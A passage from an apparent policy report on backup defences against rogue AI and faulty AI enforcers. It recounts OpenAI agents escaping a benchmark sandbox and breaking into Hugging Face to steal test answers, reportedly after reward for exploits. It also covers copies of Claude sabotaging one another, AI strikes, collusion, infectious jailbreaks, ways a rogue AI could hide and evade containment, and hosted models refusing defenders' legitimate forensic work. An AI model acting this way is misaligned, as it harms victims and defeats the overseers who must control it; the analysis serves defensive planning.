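The most detailed account of what people would need for human-run defences comes from a role-playing exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND began holding in spring 2025. The 50 players, divided into four groups, took the parts of senior US officials meeting to advise the president in a crisis. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

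In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there were similar attacks abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

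In the first turn, the players most urgently wanted to know who was behind the attack, because their preferred responses were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A weaker reserve could be useful here because it could start on those measures before anyone had identified the attacker.

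The players also found that they lacked most of what they wanted to use:

- They had no way to shut down particular robots, vehicles or control systems while leaving others running, and didn't know which were most at risk.
- They couldn't analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and many pointed out that most of the experts work for private companies.
- They wanted to strike back at the rogue AI in the second turn but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons.
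- One group realised that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the officials might have no trustworthy way to talk to companies and allies.
- They needed backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.
- There was no plan that told them what to do.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the designers had decided in advance how far the AI would spread. The exercise recorded what the players asked for but didn't test whether any of it would work. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and the officials were there to make policy, so nobody tried to disconnect anything.

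Still, apart from analysing models and counterattacking, little on the list needs a highly capable AI. A phone system that doesn't depend on the public network, clean backups and a register of dangerous machines are ordinary emergency preparations. In every run, at least some players said that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI, which is a reason to give the human team a modest AI assistant as well.

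Generous and colleagues independently recommend setting up dedicated teams and resources in advance in case a malicious AI escapes human control. They also propose studying rogue AI on a machine with no network connection, which would give such a team something to practise on. They warn that developers train AI models on public text, which includes discussions of how to detect and stop malicious AI, and compare this to handing an enemy the war plans. A reserve team would therefore have to keep some of its procedures secret, although officials who want a reserve to discipline the enforcer need to show that the reserve works.

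Governments can retain private specialists to staff human-run defences, as the European Union does for its Cybersecurity Reserve. Keeping the specialists' skills fresh while an AI does the daily work is harder than hiring them.

### Cutting off what a rogue AI runs on

Gruetzemacher lists five things that a rogue AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. Containment means cutting off the AI's access to enough of these that it can no longer operate freely or spread, without necessarily destroying it.

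He sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption they justify:

- In Class 0 the response stays within about one facility. People watch the system more closely, isolate the affected machines and may deploy AI countermeasures.
- In Class 1 they shut down groups of data centres, disconnect parts of the network or disable robots.
- In Class 2 they shut down critical infrastructure such as power, and accept that this could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

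As a rule of thumb, people should use a class of measures when the harm from the incident is about as large as the harm from the measures. He expects a big jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that has got beyond one data centre has probably reached many places, so shutting down two or three may rarely be enough.

A human-run reserve would be best suited to Class 0 and the lower part of Class 1. It would be especially valuable in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period after a capable AI has begun to operate independently but before it has spread or set up spare infrastructure. The AI still depends on computers that people can identify, so disconnecting them could end the incident. He does not estimate how long the window lasts.

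Once the window closes, the difficulty of eliminating a rogue AI depends on how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself. A large population of fairly simple copies could be hard to eliminate because they run on so many machines, including home computers and phones that no emergency team controls. The worst case is a highly capable AI that is also deeply embedded and has prepared for attempts to contain it.

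Containment also has to end eventually, and if people reconnect everything while the AI survives, they face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might hide pieces of itself on many consumer devices and arrange to reassemble when the news suggested that people were lowering their guard. One sure remedy is to leave some systems disconnected or replace the hardware, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage is already immense.

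A weaker reserve can therefore contain an AI without being able to eradicate it, and the harm from containment grows each day. If the active enforcer was the only system able to eradicate the AI, and it is broken or dismissed, the reserve has to keep the restrictions in place until a replacement is ready. Gruetzemacher recommends reducing the harm from shutdowns beforehand, for example by securing food supplies. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown when they need one, and the threat of a shutdown might deter an AI from trying to take control. Even if deterrence fails, as Generous and colleagues fear it might, food stocks would let a reserve keep the restrictions in place for longer.

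Cut-offs of this kind work the same way whoever directs the system, an advantage that no AI reserve has. A forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that people who could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also be safer from one that faithfully serves a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. The same would apply to an enforcer whose owner had turned it against the public.

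### Why shutting down the internet isn't a shortcut

Vermeer looked at three ways to switch off the internet if a rogue AI spreads through it, and found none of them reliable.

One option is to disrupt routing, the system by which networks tell each other where to send data. Governments would need nearly all the large companies at the core of the internet to withdraw their routes at about the same time. Most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

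Another option is to take down the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This is politically easier, since nine of the 12 organisations that run those servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries. But many computers keep local copies of the addresses, so most lookups would still work for about a day. Even after that, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Losing domain names, which exist for people's convenience, would probably hurt people more than the AI.

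The last approach is to disconnect networks physically. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks to each other, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disconnecting them all would take too long to be useful. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

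All three approaches could slow a rogue AI's spread or contain it, but none would remove it. People would have to organise the removal without the internet. Vermeer also examined nuclear explosions in space, which would damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Their effects on the AI would be uncertain, and they would carry a serious risk of nuclear retaliation.

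Vermeer's findings don't rule out disconnection. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up a network or cutting power to a data centre, and says they are probably critical parts of a wider strategy. Gruetzemacher adds that a partial disruption can help even if some copying continues. A reserve should therefore prepare to disconnect particular places, with agreements already signed by the people who control them. Vermeer also thinks that planning with partners before a crisis would make quick local and national responses possible, and that these would do less damage than one country taking global action alone.

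### The speed gap

The strongest argument against human-run defences is that they may be too slow. A Vox article on Vermeer's research says a rogue AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown would copy itself to other servers before people could shut it down. Gruetzemacher likewise warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Neither gives measured response times for people dealing with a rogue AI. The AI agent that fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds, though only one step in one attack, suggests how much faster than people a rogue AI could act.

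How much the gap matters depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose people take six hours to react. If rogue copies double every day, there will be about 19 percent more of them by then, which hardly changes the task. If they double every hour, there will be 64 times as many. In practice, the need to transfer weights and find suitable hardware would slow copying.

Responding to a problem takes several steps, each of which can add delay: somebody must notice the problem, establish what it is, get permission to act and carry out the action. The players in the RAND exercise were stuck on the middle steps because they couldn't tell who was attacking, and their options depended on knowing that. Faster computers alone would not have solved this.

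People can remove the wait for permission by deciding in advance, as with the circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents. A data centre could cut its outside connections as soon as the enforcer stopped sending a regular signal, without waiting for a human or AI to decide. Gruetzemacher wants such cut-offs to fail safe, so that a damaged cut-off disconnects the system instead of leaving it running. But an intelligent adversary could learn the limits and stay just inside them, or trigger false alarms until the operators made the cut-off less sensitive.

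False alarms also limit how drastic an automatic response can be. Taking a data centre offline for an hour by mistake is a nuisance, but a mistaken national blackout could kill people. For measures on that scale, Gruetzemacher wants very reliable confirmation and approval from the highest political level, although he admits that confirmation may not arrive quickly. A human-run reserve will therefore be faster at taking small, reversible measures than large ones. This is a reason to use the small ones early, while they might still be enough.

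A dormant AI could narrow the gap because it reads and reacts faster than people do, but it can only act at human pace if a person has to approve each action. Letting it act without approval means its operators give up much of the control that made a weaker AI attractive. A reasonable compromise is to let the AI disconnect machines on its own, since people can reconnect them later, and require approval before it deletes anything or enters somebody else's system.

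### Which tasks a weaker reserve could cover

The evidence is better for some of the enforcer's tasks than for others. The table lists a judgement for each task, assuming a trained human team assisted by an older AI.

| Task | Could a weaker reserve do it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a known data centre or network | Yes | Working communications and physical access |
| Cut off computing power | Mostly | Cooperation from owners, and few copies on private devices |
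| Restore essential services | Yes, over days or weeks | Clean backups that the rogue AI couldn't reach |
| Identify who is behind an attack | Partly | Quick access to experts and to the AI model |
| Find hidden copies | Slowly | Containment that holds in the meantime |
| Remove a capable AI that has spread worldwide | Probably not | A hunter/killer AI that is both strong and controllable |
| Check that a much stronger replacement is safe | Not reliably | Simple tests that favour the checker |

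The reserve is well suited to isolation and cutting off computing power because these depend more on physical access than on intelligence. It is also well suited to restoring services, which organisations already do after ordinary cyberattacks and can begin before they have found the culprit. It is weak at tasks that require outthinking its opponent.

If most of the enforcer's value lies in finding rogue AI that nobody has noticed, a reserve that handles three tasks well might supply only 20 percent of the protection, so counting rows is a poor way to measure coverage. In the earlier illustration, 20 percent was too little to make dismissal any more attractive. But a weaker reserve may be cheaper to run, and if it cost 5 instead of 15 once it had taken over, 20 percent coverage would lower the misconduct that officials tolerate from 80 to 75. The effect on the enforcer's behaviour would be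 small, and most of the reserve's value would come from covering breakdowns.

A human team would do best in a dispute with an enforcer that runs in a few known places. However clever the enforcer was, people could cut the power to those data centres and keep essential services going while they looked for a replacement. If the enforcer had already left copies elsewhere, the team would start in the lower half of the table.

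## A rival developer's models as the reserve

A rival developer's best model could probably cover more of the enforcer's work than an older model or a human team could, because it is likely to be nearly as capable as the enforcer. Other customers have already paid for most of its development, and their daily use exposes faults that could go unnoticed in a dormant system. The rival model also has a separate owner, so a government that lost access to the enforcer in a dispute with its developer would still have the reserve.

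The rival would also want the enforcer's contract. This competition should help discipline the enforcer, as a second supplier can in defence procurement, but it gives the rival a reason to exaggerate the enforcer's faults.

No government is known to have kept such a reserve. The closest case is Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese model during its response to an intrusion in July 2026. It is a good argument for having a substitute ready, but the substitute did less than some press reports suggested.

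### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work. The agents had no direct internet access, only a connection to a server for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

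Hugging Face later published a technical timeline of about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 9 and 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) summarises it. The agents got into the company's internal systems, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the benchmark. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, gives a fuller account. The agents also gained the ability to change the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes.

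Hugging Face already used language models to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with first noticing the intrusion. However, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), the security software pieced together the first signals but did not rate the alert as serious enough to call out the staff on duty. A more capable reserve would not have fixed this failure to alert staff.

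The attacker's last recorded action came after the security team cut network access, as noze reports. Staff also closed the flaw that had let the agents in, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day, still unaware of its own role. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

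### What the substitute model did

To work out what the attacker had done, Hugging Face first used hosted models, which the developer runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to the technical timeline as reported by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

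The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Hugging Face ran this one on its own machines. AI agents built on GLM-5.2 went through more than 17,000 logged events, reconstructed their order, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

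The model also helped decode the attacker's disguised messages. noze reports that once the team could reproduce the attacker's encoding, it recovered four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had found.

Hugging Face describes GLM-5.2 only as a tool for analysing the logs, and lists the steps that ended the intrusion separately. Some press reports credited the model with more than Hugging Face claims. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, wrote that the company had used the Chinese model to "rein in" the rogue agent. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company had used it to detect the attack, under a headline about battling the attack.

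OpenAI's account is more ambiguous. It credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the activity and mentions open-source models alongside containment, but it doesn't describe anything GLM-5.2 did to block the attacker. The timing also counts against the press version. Hugging Face based its reconstruction on the attacker's logs, which it recovered from an outside computer while it was stopping the intrusion, so its analysis of those logs can hardly have stopped the attack.

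GLM-5.2 may still have helped the clean-up by showing which credentials to replace. But part of the clean-up didn't depend on understanding the attack. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, reports that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because leftover benchmark code looked exactly like real malware. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists rebuilding, mass credential replacement and AI-assisted analysis as the response that worked.

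The analysis didn't identify the culprit either. Hugging Face learned this from OpenAI.

These accounts come mostly from the two companies involved, so Siddik (2026) treats their claims as preliminary in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*. Hugging Face also has a business interest in open models, and nobody has published a comparison with how fast another model or a human team would have done the same work. The case is good evidence that a substitute from another developer can take over the analysis of an attack at short notice, but it gives no evidence that the substitute could find rogue AI by itself or force it out.

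Commey (2026), writing about substitutes in general in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, says that a model may be good enough to replace another at finding software flaws but not at reconstructing an incident or installing repairs. A government would therefore have to measure how well a rival's model could cover each task.

### Refusal at the moment of need

An investigator and an attacker may send a model the same malicious code, and a filter that checks only the code can't distinguish between them. Siddik points out that a safeguard designed to stop an attacker can just as easily stop the person responding to the attack.

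Researchers met the same obstacle when they had plenty of time. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), they divided the incident into four steps, built a test environment for each and ran models through every step 64 times. Cyber filters kept them from using the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models consistently, and they couldn't run GPT-5.6 Sol at all on two of the four steps. Switching from one company's hosted model to another's may therefore lead to a second refusal.

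A refusal can also be easy to overlook. CNA reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model. A government that chose Fable as its reserve might think it had a frontier system and discover only in an emergency that the older model was answering.

Developers can offer trusted access, which gives approved defenders help that the public doesn't get. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the incident. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, argued for this kind of controlled access instead of removing safeguards. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

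Lee is sceptical. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is", he writes, and the dates support him. OpenAI announced Hugging Face's admission on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended. But a government planning a reserve could sign the agreement years before any attack and submit samples of real attack data to check that the filters let them through. Refusal by a filter is probably the easiest of a hosted reserve's problems to solve.

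### When a government withdraws the model

Trusted access is less useful if the supplier has to switch the model off. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

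The models were Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forlini reports that the government acted after hearing that somebody had found a way round Fable's cyber safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own safeguards. A country with an enforcer from Anthropic and a reserve from OpenAI could have had trouble with both at about the same time, because the same government can give orders to both companies even though they have different owners.

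Fable was evidently back in service by mid-July, at least for some American customers, since Hugging Face tried to use it. A reserve might have been needed only for weeks. Even so, when a model is suddenly withdrawn, other customers also start looking for a replacement immediately. The fees they pay make a rival's model cheap to keep as a reserve, but these customers also take up the rival's computers. A government would need a contract guaranteeing it enough computing power when demand was highest.

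Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is an encouraging but atypical example of changing suppliers under pressure. The company's business is hosting open models, and it already had suitable machines and staff who knew how to run them. A government agency starting from nothing would probably take much longer to switch.

### When the supplier is the source

A rival's separate ownership is a clear advantage if the enforcer goes wrong, but it may be a disadvantage if the rogue AI came from the rival. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. If it had asked OpenAI for help with the analysis, it would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company whose agents were responsible.

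There is no sign that OpenAI would have misused the evidence, and it disclosed its role the day after discovering it. But a supplier in this position has a conflict of interest, and its model may share the fault the investigators are looking for. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was also a model that a defender might well have chosen.

The supplier might not know that it is the source. According to *Deviant Machines*, an OpenAI team had seen problematic behaviour by late May, but raising it internally didn't lead to an adequate response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have made the problem worse, because agents sometimes received rewards after using exploits to complete their tasks. A customer that asked such a supplier whether its systems were under control could get a sincere but wrong answer.

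After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the prototype and cut off its researchers' access to it. This was sensible, but a reserve built on that prototype would have become unavailable during the crisis. A government could reduce this risk by keeping reserves from two developers, or a copy of one model that no developer can switch off.

### Hosted models and local copies

Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run on local machines before an incident. It says this prevents a filter from locking the defenders out and lets the attacker's data and any stolen credentials stay on site. noze likewise recommends that an incident plan name the model to use when the usual one refuses.

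A government might also persuade a developer to install a copy of a closed model (one whose weights the developer doesn't publish) on government computers. The table compares these arrangements. The entries for the licensed copy are inferences, since its terms would depend on the contract.

| | Hosted, ordinary access | Hosted, trusted access | Open-weight model, local copy | Closed model, licensed local copy |
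|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might a filter refuse the work? | Yes | Less likely | The operator can change the filter | Depends on the contract |
| Can the supplier switch it off? | Yes | Yes | No | Not directly |
| Who sees the evidence? | Supplier and customer | Supplier and customer | Customer only | Customer only |
| Whose hardware runs it? | Supplier's | Supplier's | Customer's | Customer's |
| How capable is it? | Frontier | Frontier | Behind on hacking tests | Frontier |

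The licensed copy seems the best option in theory, but developers might refuse to supply it because anyone who stole the weights could use them without supervision. A new law or export order could also forbid a government from using a copy that still worked.

Local copies need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter took up only four bits, the weights alone would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2. A government that downloaded the weights but left the hardware for later would need a long time to put the reserve into service.

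The strongest open-weight models now tend to be Chinese, which raises a different problem for Western governments. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that such models could contain backdoors, hidden flaws that someone could exploit later. But he opposes a general ban because it would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly conclude that open-weight models are a more capable and more politically exposed hedge than people usually assume.

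A local copy keeps the evidence away from the supplier, but it doesn't remove any backdoor in the model. The danger depends on what the model is allowed to do. A backdoor would have far fewer opportunities to cause harm in a forensic tool that only reads copies of logs on an isolated machine than in an enforcer that can disconnect other people's computers. Officials could let a foreign model analyse the evidence and leave any action to their own staff, though this would be somewhat slower.

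### How far open-weight models trail

The gap seems small in general work and larger in hacking. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although Anthropic and OpenAI had more advanced models by July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test of Kimi K3's cyber skills that same month by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

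One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. In another, ExploitBench, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The most serious outcome was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models | Kimi K3 as a share |
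|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 | About 15% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | 0% |

The choice of measure would determine any coverage figure based on one of these shares. In the earlier illustration, 60 percent coverage was enough to restrain the enforcer considerably, but 15 percent would have made no difference.

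Which measure is more relevant depends on the task. Reconstructing 60 percent of an attack is useful to an investigation, but getting 60 percent of the way to removing a rogue AI may achieve nothing, because the surviving copies can spread again. Open-weight reserves are therefore likely to cover investigation better than removal, which fits what GLM-5.2 did at Hugging Face.

These tests measure attacking, though, and an enforcer mostly defends. Finding a hidden copy of a rogue AI probably draws on some of the same skills, but nobody has shown that the gap is the same size for that work. The ExploitBench result also comes from a single benchmark with a wide margin of error.

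The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but an ordinary customer would not get that version. For a task that the safeguards block, a hosted frontier model could have lower coverage than a weaker open one.

Open-weight models are also improving. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench overall, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. That would make it a better reserve, but criminals can download it too, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

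### The dispute over open weights for defenders

The Hugging Face case quickly led to a policy debate about open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that defenders needed the same capabilities as attackers and that open models were the fastest way to supply them. The chip maker Nvidia founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open tools for defenders. Its members and other companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*.

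Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed with part of the letter. He accepted that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and said his company had never advocated banning them. But he denied that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Where attackers have a strong advantage, he thought open access was at least as likely to help them more, and he wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question. All the main participants have a commercial interest in the answer. Hugging Face hosts open models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

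Commey offers a way to analyse the disagreement. Suppose a developer keeps a model closed. Some people will get hold of an equivalent anyway, by stealing it, building their own or finding a foreign alternative. The question is who has to wait longest. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the model is worth *q* to someone who has it, then publishing it adds this much to the group's expected capability at time *t*:

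*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average (a rate of 0.95 a year) and defenders after about 1.43 years (0.70 a year). These rates are assumed rather than measured. After one year, publication would add 39 percent of the model's value for attackers and 50 percent for defenders. This supports Delangue's side, because keeping the model closed would hold back defenders more than attackers.

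However, opportunists with few resources may have almost no other way to get such a model. Their λ is close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the model's full value. If there are many of them, or if the harm they do is hard to reverse, Amodei could be right even though sophisticated attackers gain little. Commey compares four policies, ranging between controlled access and publication with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

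A government can want a reserve without taking a side in this dispute, because only the government needs a working copy. One of Commey's four policies comes close to this, with selected defenders receiving the model early and the developer publishing it later. The defenders gain a head start only if they have the model working before it is published and before attackers find a substitute.

Under Commey's assumptions, if defenders finish deployment at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and publication comes after τ years, the chance of a head start is:

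μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose publication comes after six months and attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate. Defenders who need three months on average to deploy the model have a 74 percent chance of a head start. If they need a year, the chance falls to 32 percent. Early access would therefore do little for a government that hadn't already bought the hardware and trained the staff.

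If the developer never publishes the model, the government's copy would be valuable to thieves for as long as it was more capable than any model they could get elsewhere. Commey's calculation leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. A government would have to guard its reserve about as carefully as the developer guards the original, or the reserve could become a source of rogue AI.

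## The case for several active enforcers, or for prevention, instead of an idle reserve

A reserve of older models, human teams or a rival's models would be idle most of the time. Several enforcers could instead share the work every day, so that officials never have to rely on an unused system. Alternatively, the money could go towards keeping rogue AI from escaping, because a reserve might take over too late. Vermeer favoured prevention after examining the emergency options, and other researchers have proposed AI systems that police one another. They weren't arguing against a standby reserve, so applying their work to that choice is an inference.

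### Three enforcers that share the work

Engineers call a system active-active if all its units work at once, and active-standby if one unit works while another waits. Suppose a country runs three enforcers at once, each able to carry half the load. If one fails, the other two can still do all the work, whereas with only two such enforcers, losing one would halve the protection.

Suppose also that each enforcer is out of action 5 percent of the time, and that they fail independently. The country has full protection whenever at least two of the three are working:

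0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3%

With only two enforcers, both have to be working, which happens 90.3 percent of the time.

A single large enforcer with an equally large reserve could do better, but only if the reserve starts when officials need it. If it starts with probability *s* and switchover takes no time, the country has full protection for a fraction 0.95 + 0.05*s* of the time. This matches the three active enforcers when *s* is about 86 percent, so the active enforcers are better if the reserve fails to start more than about one time in seven. They also need less total capacity, 150 percent of the load instead of 200.

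When several enforcers are active, daily work quickly shows whether each one can do its job. If one drops out, the others already have the permissions, data and staff they need, so they only have to take on more cases. The evidence from defence procurement also fits this arrangement better than an idle reserve.

Sharing the work also makes dismissal easier. In the earlier illustration, protection was worth 100 and an enforcer's budget was 20, so we can assume that each half-size enforcer costs 10. Officials could dismiss one of the three without losing any protection, so they would have little reason to tolerate misconduct. But if they then dismissed one of the remaining two, they would lose protection worth 50 and save only 10, so they would tolerate up to 40 of harm from either. To be able to dismiss another enforcer without losing protection, they would have to hire a new third one quickly.

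The spare capacity is also easy to lose. While all three enforcers are working, each uses only two-thirds of its capacity, and officials may be tempted to give them more to do. If the work grows until all three are fully busy, losing one leaves a third of it undone. Officials might not notice this risk until an enforcer fails.

### No member stronger than the rest

Several enforcers could also restrain one another, provided that no enforcer is stronger than all the others combined, which is Hendrycks's condition for an AI Leviathan. If we assume for simplicity that their strengths add up, no enforcer can hold more than half the total.

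Three equal enforcers meet the condition comfortably, because an offender would face twice its own strength. Two would be at a stalemate, so losing one of three leaves enough capacity for the work but no majority to restrain either of the remaining two. A country that wanted both the capacity and the majority after a failure would need to start with four. An offender might also have accomplices. It would need one ally to outnumber the rest among three equal enforcers, and two among five.

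Hendrycks doubts that power will stay evenly spread. He points out that eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of the world's population, and expects a similarly unequal coalition of AIs to be less effective. A lead can also grow quickly. If one of three equal enforcers doubles its strength every year while the others grow by 50 percent, it becomes stronger than both of them together in the third year. A government could limit each enforcer's share of the computing power, but an enforcer could still pull ahead by using the same hardware more efficiently.

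### An AI police force

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give a more detailed proposal for mutual policing in *Safety Cases*, a report on how developers could argue that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They call the general approach coup-proofing, after the methods governments use to protect themselves against coups. In their "AI police force", some AI systems, called watchdogs, monitor others, called workers. A watchdog is rewarded if it convincingly shows that a worker or another watchdog has attempted something unacceptable, and punished if its report is invalid or unjustified.

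The purpose is to make misconduct a bad bet. If *P* is the chance that somebody catches an offender, an AI system should behave as long as:

*U*(behaving) > *U*(getting away with it) × (1 − *P*) + *U*(getting caught) × *P*

Each *U* is the value the AI places on that outcome. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, an AI tries to maximise a reward between 0 and 1. It gets 0.9 by default and 0 if it is caught misbehaving. Even if successful misconduct earned the full 1, misconduct would raise the AI's expected reward only if the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent.

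More active enforcers raise that chance. Suppose each fellow enforcer has an independent 6 percent chance of catching an offender. In the example, one isn't enough to deter misconduct, but two are, because together they have an 11.6 percent chance. A cold standby is switched off and doesn't catch anyone, so active enforcers have a clear advantage in this respect.

Clymer and colleagues identify two problems with the police force. Humans may be unable to verify the watchdogs' accusations reliably, and the watchdogs and workers may coordinate to earn higher rewards. Verification may be hard if the offence is highly technical. Punishing watchdogs for reports that humans can't confirm could then teach them not to report the most sophisticated offenders.

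The researchers suggest discouraging coordination by training the systems to have goals that are unlikely to coincide, and by arranging their work so that serious damage would require many of them to cooperate. The scheme also assumes that developers understand what the AIs want. Clymer and colleagues rate the strength of this kind of argument as moderate at best, and acknowledge that strongly superhuman systems might escape the incentives.

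### What several active enforcers would cost

Every active enforcer needs permission to inspect and disconnect other people's computers, which makes it worth hijacking. If attackers have a 2 percent chance each year of hijacking any particular enforcer, they have a 5.9 percent chance of hijacking at least one of three. An older model stored on disconnected drives would add much less risk.

Officials could require two of the three enforcers to agree before any drastic action. If hijackings are independent, attackers would have about a 0.1 percent chance of controlling two enforcers in the same year. But a second enforcer would have to examine each proposed drastic action, which would use up spare capacity. And if one enforcer failed, either of the other two could block every drastic action by refusing to agree.

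Enforcers might also mistake one another for rogue AI. SecurityWeek reports an experiment in which Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Within four hours, every copy had concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing it and had tried to disable or outlast them. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly killed rival processes and used self-replicating malware.

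Real enforcers would have compatible jobs and information about each other, so the experiment exaggerates the danger. Still, enforcers are meant to find and stop suspicious software, and another enforcer scanning the same network might look suspicious. A shared register of each enforcer's activities would help, but a hijacker could use it to find the other enforcers.

Daily contact also gives enforcers more chances to collude. Clymer and colleagues describe a coordinated attack in which many AI systems misbehave at once, before developers can tighten their controls. They also describe a strike, in which AI systems privately threaten to shut down infrastructure such as hospitals or electricity grids unless developers help them escape. If all three enforcers went on strike, only a reserve outside the group could replace them.

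Enforcers could corrupt one another even if they don't want to collude. Clymer and colleagues discuss infectious jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an AI ignore its rules and pass the same input to other AIs. They suggest restricting communication between systems and quarantining any system that misbehaves. However, enforcers that communicate less are more likely to interfere with each other's work.

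Over time, officials would come under pressure to merge the enforcers or make them specialise. Keeping three enforcers that can all protect banks, hospitals and the power grid would look wasteful, and giving each its own sector would save money. After a few years, the enforcer on the power grid would know equipment that the others had never handled, and the country would have three enforcers it could not replace instead of one. The companies behind them might also merge. Officials could rotate the enforcers between sectors every few months, but this would mean frequent handovers and some loss of expertise.

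### Why a reserve may come too late

The argument for prevention rests on how quickly rogue copies could multiply. If their number doubles every *d* days, then a gap in enforcement of *t* days multiplies it by:

2^(*t*/*d*)

The table gives this multiple for several doubling times and switchover times. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

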